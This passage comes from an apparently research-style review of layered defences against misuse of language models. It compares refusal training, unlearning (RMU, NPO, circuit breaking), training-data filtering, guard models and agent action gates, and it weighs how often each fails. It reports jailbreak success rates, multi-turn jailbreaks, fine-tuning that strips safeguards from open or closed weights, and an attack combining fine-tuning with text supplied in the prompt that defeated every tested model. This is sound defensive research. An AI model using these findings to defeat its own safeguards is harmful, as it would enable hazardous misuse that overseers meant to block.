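Refusals alone leave many harmful requests for a second defence to catch. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific subjects, built around substances and concepts that official regulations class as hazardous. GPT-4.1's replies broke the test's safety policy on 50.3% of the requests, and GPT-5's did on 20.4%. On a smaller set of requests, a jailbreak spread over several turns raised o4-mini's rate from 25% to about 95%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more reliably.

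The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues found the ripple effect comes closest to comparing the same model with neither defence, each one alone, and both. They trained one version of each model only to refuse 100 harmful requests. They trained the combined version on the same refusals, but added a loss, closely based on NPO, that made harmful replies less likely. They trained two others without any examples of refusals, one with RMU and one with circuit breaking. The table shows how often each version gave harmful replies to 100 new requests, and how often it refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each cell gives the figure for Llama-3.1-8B first, then Mistral-7B.

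| Version | Handwritten jailbreaks | Automated rewriting of the prompt | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.8%, 74.2% | 80%, 73% | 4.0%, 2.8% |
| Refusal only | 54.3%, 27.3% | 69%, 65% | 4.4%, 5.6% |
| RMU only | 0.5%, 14.6% | 9%, 52% | 11.6%, 2.0% |
| Circuit breaking only | 3.9%, 7.4% | 7%, 19% | 5.2%, 10.0% |
| Refusal and NPO-like unlearning | 0.8%, 1.7% | 15%, 26% | 29.6%, 7.2% |

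The combined version differs from the refusal-only one by a single loss, so the difference in their results shows what unlearning adds. Adding unlearning cut harmful replies under automated rewriting from 69% to 15% in Llama and from 65% to 26% in Mistral. This is good evidence that a second layer inside the model can help against prompt-based attacks. The effect of adding refusal to unlearning is less clear, because the main results don't include a version with only the NPO-like loss. The combined version did much better than RMU in Mistral, but slightly worse in Llama, where it also refused far more harmless questions.

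These numbers warrant some caution. Both models were chat models that already had some refusal training, so even the "neither" version could refuse. The added refusal training used only a hundred examples, very few by commercial standards, which left more room for unlearning to help. The requests covered harm in general rather than technical knowledge, and none of the attacks altered the weights.

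Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, also train the two defences together. Their loss for one request is

−log π(refusal | request, start of harmful reply) + (2/β) · log(1 + [π(harmful reply | request) / π_ref(harmful reply | request)]^β)

The first term of the joint loss teaches the model to refuse even after a harmful reply has begun, and the second is the NPO loss. In DPO, the push towards refusal and the push away from the harmful reply both weaken as the model learns, whereas in the joint loss only the push away from the harmful reply weakens and the push towards refusal keeps its full weight.

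Zhao and colleagues report that combining refusal training with unlearning makes models considerably more resistant to several kinds of jailbreak, including those that write the start of the model's reply and those spread over several turns. But both defences are trained on the same set of harmful replies, so a kind of request that set doesn't cover could get past both.

Evidence on hazardous science is less encouraging. Jiang and colleagues tested RMU on their own requests and found that it lowered policy violations in biology from 93.0% to 87.0% in Zephyr-7B and from 79.2% to 57.2% in Mixtral-8x7B. Across all six subjects, the rate fell by only 0.7 points in Zephyr and 3.1 in Mixtral. Unlearning is meant to be narrow, so the small change in other subjects is unsurprising, but the fall in biology is also much smaller than expected from RMU's effect on the WMDP score.

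One likely reason is that the test counts policy violations, and an answer that complies but is wrong can still count. If so, the figures understate how much useful help RMU removed. Another reason may be that the requests cover biology missing from the forget set. Both models also complied with most of the requests before unlearning, so the experiment mainly shows what RMU does where refusals are weak.

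A developer assessing the two defences together would want to know whether a harmless reply to a harmful request came from ignorance or from refusal training. Jiang and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in five models. They asked each model whether it had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in the harmful requests. If it answered yes, they attributed its harmless replies to alignment, and otherwise to ignorance. They attributed most of the harmless replies to alignment.

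This is the right distinction, but the method depends on models judging their own knowledge correctly. That is especially doubtful after unlearning, since Gu and colleagues found that an RMU model rarely responded that it didn't know. Checking whether the model can answer once it stops refusing would be more reliable.

Against an attacker with prompt access, then, a second defence helps most when the jailbreak disguises the request but not the answer, and least when the prompt hides the subject from the model altogether.

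### Customers who can fine-tune the model

A customer who fine-tunes a model changes the weights that both defences depend on, so one round of training could weaken both. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens each defence comes from separate experiments, so we don't know how often it weakens both in the same model.

In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, training on harmless text was enough to defeat circuit breaking. A company that trains a model on its own documents could therefore accidentally weaken both defences.

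The provider can apply unlearning after the customer's training, as Li and colleagues proposed, and could restore refusals at the same stage. It would then have to test refusals again, because Dang and colleagues showed that unlearning can change them. Repeating both defences for every customer might also undo some of what the customer taught the model.

The provider also keeps control of any filters on prompts and replies, and the customer's training can't alter them. Checking the training data is less dependable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that monitoring may be difficult and that customers can fine-tune closed models to remove their safeguards.

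### Attackers who hold the weights

Once the weights are public, only the defences inside the model remain. Even if removing refusal and unlearning takes two steps, an attacker only has to succeed once and can then share the altered model with people who lack the skill to alter it themselves.

A defence that made fine-tuning much harder would change this. Qi and colleagues retested two defences said to do so, TAR and a related method, RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise. Repeating attacks from the original papers, with some chance variation between runs, was enough to make both fail. Under some of the original settings, the worst of five runs against RepNoise produced a model almost as harmful as the one without the defence.

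They compare such claims to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Claims about unlearning should be similarly specific, and for open weights they would have to cover any change an attacker can make. A developer who publishes a model because it has "two independent safeguards" may be overestimating how well it is protected.

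### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-weight models, trained from scratch, also show how well filtering works as a defence. The filter searched every document for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version discarded all documents with at least two of them, about 8.4% of the main training data. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and let some back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the team saw no loss of general ability outside biology.

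Models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on hazardous biology as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

But a filtered model can still use information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked the models each question with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did badly even when the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking was also better against prompts that contained worked examples, while filtering was better on average against optimised strings.

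The two defences complement each other because filtering limits what the weights contain, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of a subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both resisted worked examples and direct changes to their activations better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests. This combination comes close to the tailored diversity that Littlewood and Strigini recommend.

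No model, including those with both defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the relevant text in the prompt. Fine-tuning removed circuit breaking's protection against text in the prompt, and filtering had never provided any. How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if that text is easy to find, a person could search for it without the model, so the model adds less.

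The models had no chat training and the team measured knowledge, not refusals, so this isn't a test of refusal training with unlearning. It does suggest that a second layer should have a different point of failure from the first. Filtering would fail at a different point from refusal training. An unlearning method that only suppresses knowledge also does so against some prompts, but the difference is much smaller against changes to the weights.

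### Measurements of other stacks

Two studies from 2026 measured to what extent layers of protection fail together. Neither set of layers included unlearning, so the studies can't settle whether refusal training and unlearning are independent, but they show that such measurements can easily be misleading.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small chat model with weak refusals. Two checked the wording of the prompt, and two were simple classifiers applied to the model's activations. The others were an instruction that encouraged refusal, a majority vote over several copies of the prompt with random typing errors, and a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to judge prompts and replies. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 74% of attempts against the undefended model. The guard model lowered that rate to 3% and the majority vote lowered it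 to 65%, while the other five made no clear difference.

The study also tested whether the same harmful requests got past different safeguards. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because repeated runs of the same attack on the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, well within the uncertainty of the measurement. Some requests were easier than others, and accounting for that removed 71% of the correlation.

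Anyone who measures refusal and unlearning this way will need the same baseline, because a correlation of 0.6 between their failures might reflect a shared mechanism, or only that the model answers some requests more readily than others regardless of the defence.

The guard model was also much less effective against a second attack, in which another language model read the replies and rewrote the prompts. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, despite making about a thirtieth as many attempts. It succeeded only 22% of the time against the undefended model, so the guard model seems to have stopped very little that would otherwise have worked. This comparison is rough because the 19% and 22% rates come from separate searches.

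Attacks on the full stack succeeded at a different rate from estimates based on the individual safeguards. The next table compares the measured success rate with two such estimates, which a developer could make without attacking the whole stack. The first, calculated here from Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures, multiplies the safeguards' individual failure rates. The second, which they report, counts the requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately.

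| Stack | Multiplying the rates | Requests that beat every safeguard separately | Best safeguard alone | Measured on the whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards, no guard model | 14% | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is badly wrong here, both because the safeguards have correlated weaknesses and because the attack failed on 26% of attempts with no safeguard at all. Multiplying counts those failures again for every layer. If six layers did nothing, each would have a "failure rate" of 74%. Multiplying would give 0.74⁶, or about 16%, and a developer could conclude that the layers had prevented most attacks.

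The same mistake is easy to make with refusal and unlearning. Suppose an undefended model gives a correct hazardous answer to 40% of attempts, and either defence alone lowers this to 20% (the numbers are invented). Each defence then stops half of the hazardous answers the model would have given. If the defences fail independently on those answers, both fail on a quarter of them, so the combined rate is 10% of attempts. Multiplying 20% by 20% would wrongly give 4%. Any positive correlation between the failures would raise the combined rate above 10%.

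None of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member. Their six-layer stack did better on one model, where it let through 57% and its best layer alone let through 65%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses more readily, the stack let through 6.3% and its best layer alone 5.3%. They tested only two small models, and most of the safeguards were weak, so a stack of stronger ones might gain more.

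*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a case where multiplying the miss rates of two defences does predict how often both miss. The study tested gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One gate applied 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation predicts 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both.

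Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge were worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

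Refusal and unlearning are probably more like the two judges than like the rules and a judge, since both are learned behaviours of one network. The analogy is loose because the two judges did the same job, while refusal and unlearning do different ones. Yang's results also don't cover attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

An independent layer can still be of little use. Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of the actions in a set outside the area its rules were written for. A layer can also improve on its own without strengthening the combined defence. Extra rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that had slipped past any group of three judges. A developer therefore learns less from how far unlearning lowers the WMDP score than from how often it stops an attempt that has already got past refusal.

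### What the layers cost

Unlearning usually reduces a model's general ability somewhat. In the *SoSBench* experiments, RMU lowered MMLU by about one point in both models, though losses in neighbouring subjects can be much larger than such an average. The loss also grows with the amount of unlearning. *Eraser* (2024) applied unlearning to a Llama-2 chat model that already had thorough safety training, and found that prolonged unlearning could harm its performance. The method therefore limits unlearning and, once that limit is reached, focuses on preserving the model's other abilities.

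Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from restricting what models can do, and little from teaching them to follow people's intentions. If they are right, unlearning would add to the restrictions that cause most of the loss. They acknowledge that developers usually restrict models and teach them to follow intentions at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

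Excessive refusal can be a larger drawback. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, Vicuna without safeguards failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless prompts. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack answered two. Some safeguards changed the text or instructions that reached the model, so combining them produced refusals that none produced alone.

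Unlearning also changes the information that the rest of the model uses, so it could interact with refusal training in a similar way. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, adding unlearning to refusal training made Llama refuse far more harmless questions that sound dangerous, but Mistral only slightly more. They say that including such questions in the training can reduce the problem substantially. A developer still has to measure the rate of these refusals on the finished model, because the rates measured for each defence separately can be far below the combined rate.

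### Whether the effort would do more good elsewhere

The case for stacking is strongest for a model that already exists and whose weights stay private. Filtering its training data would mean training it again, while unlearning takes only a little further training. Unlearning can stop some jailbreaks that get past refusal training, and the provider can watch for repeated attempts.

Developers can also try to create redundancy deliberately. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds a model's existing refusal mechanisms, disables them, and trains the model to refuse without them, so that it has to learn a new one. Training refusal and unlearning separately does not ensure redundancy, because neither loss rewards the model for keeping one defence working when the other fails. Developers who want redundancy should train for it, or at least test for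 it.

The argument for putting the effort elsewhere is that both defences sit in the same weights. A customer's fine-tuning can't damage a separate guard model or filter, and a provider can replace either without retraining the main model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results partly support this, since the guard model was the only safeguard that greatly reduced success in the first attack. They also show that a single outside layer can look much stronger than it is. For a private model, an outside filter still seems the better first addition to refusal training, with unlearning as a third layer if its side effects are acceptable.

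For a model whose weights will be public, filtering the training data has the best evidence behind it, and outside filters are no help. But Siddiqui and colleagues note that data filtering works only if the developer finds nearly all the data that gives rise to a capability, whereas methods applied after training can often work from a partial sample. A developer who misses too much needs an expensive new training run. Much of the filtered material is also useful to legitimate researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider with private weights could give trusted users a filtered model and a database of the missing material, since the model can use text in its prompt.

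In 2025, Qi and colleagues wrote that industry standards for reducing misuse relied mainly on refusal training. The same year, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None said exactly what they filtered, how much they removed or how they checked that it had worked, so outsiders could not tell how much protection the filtering added to the refusals.
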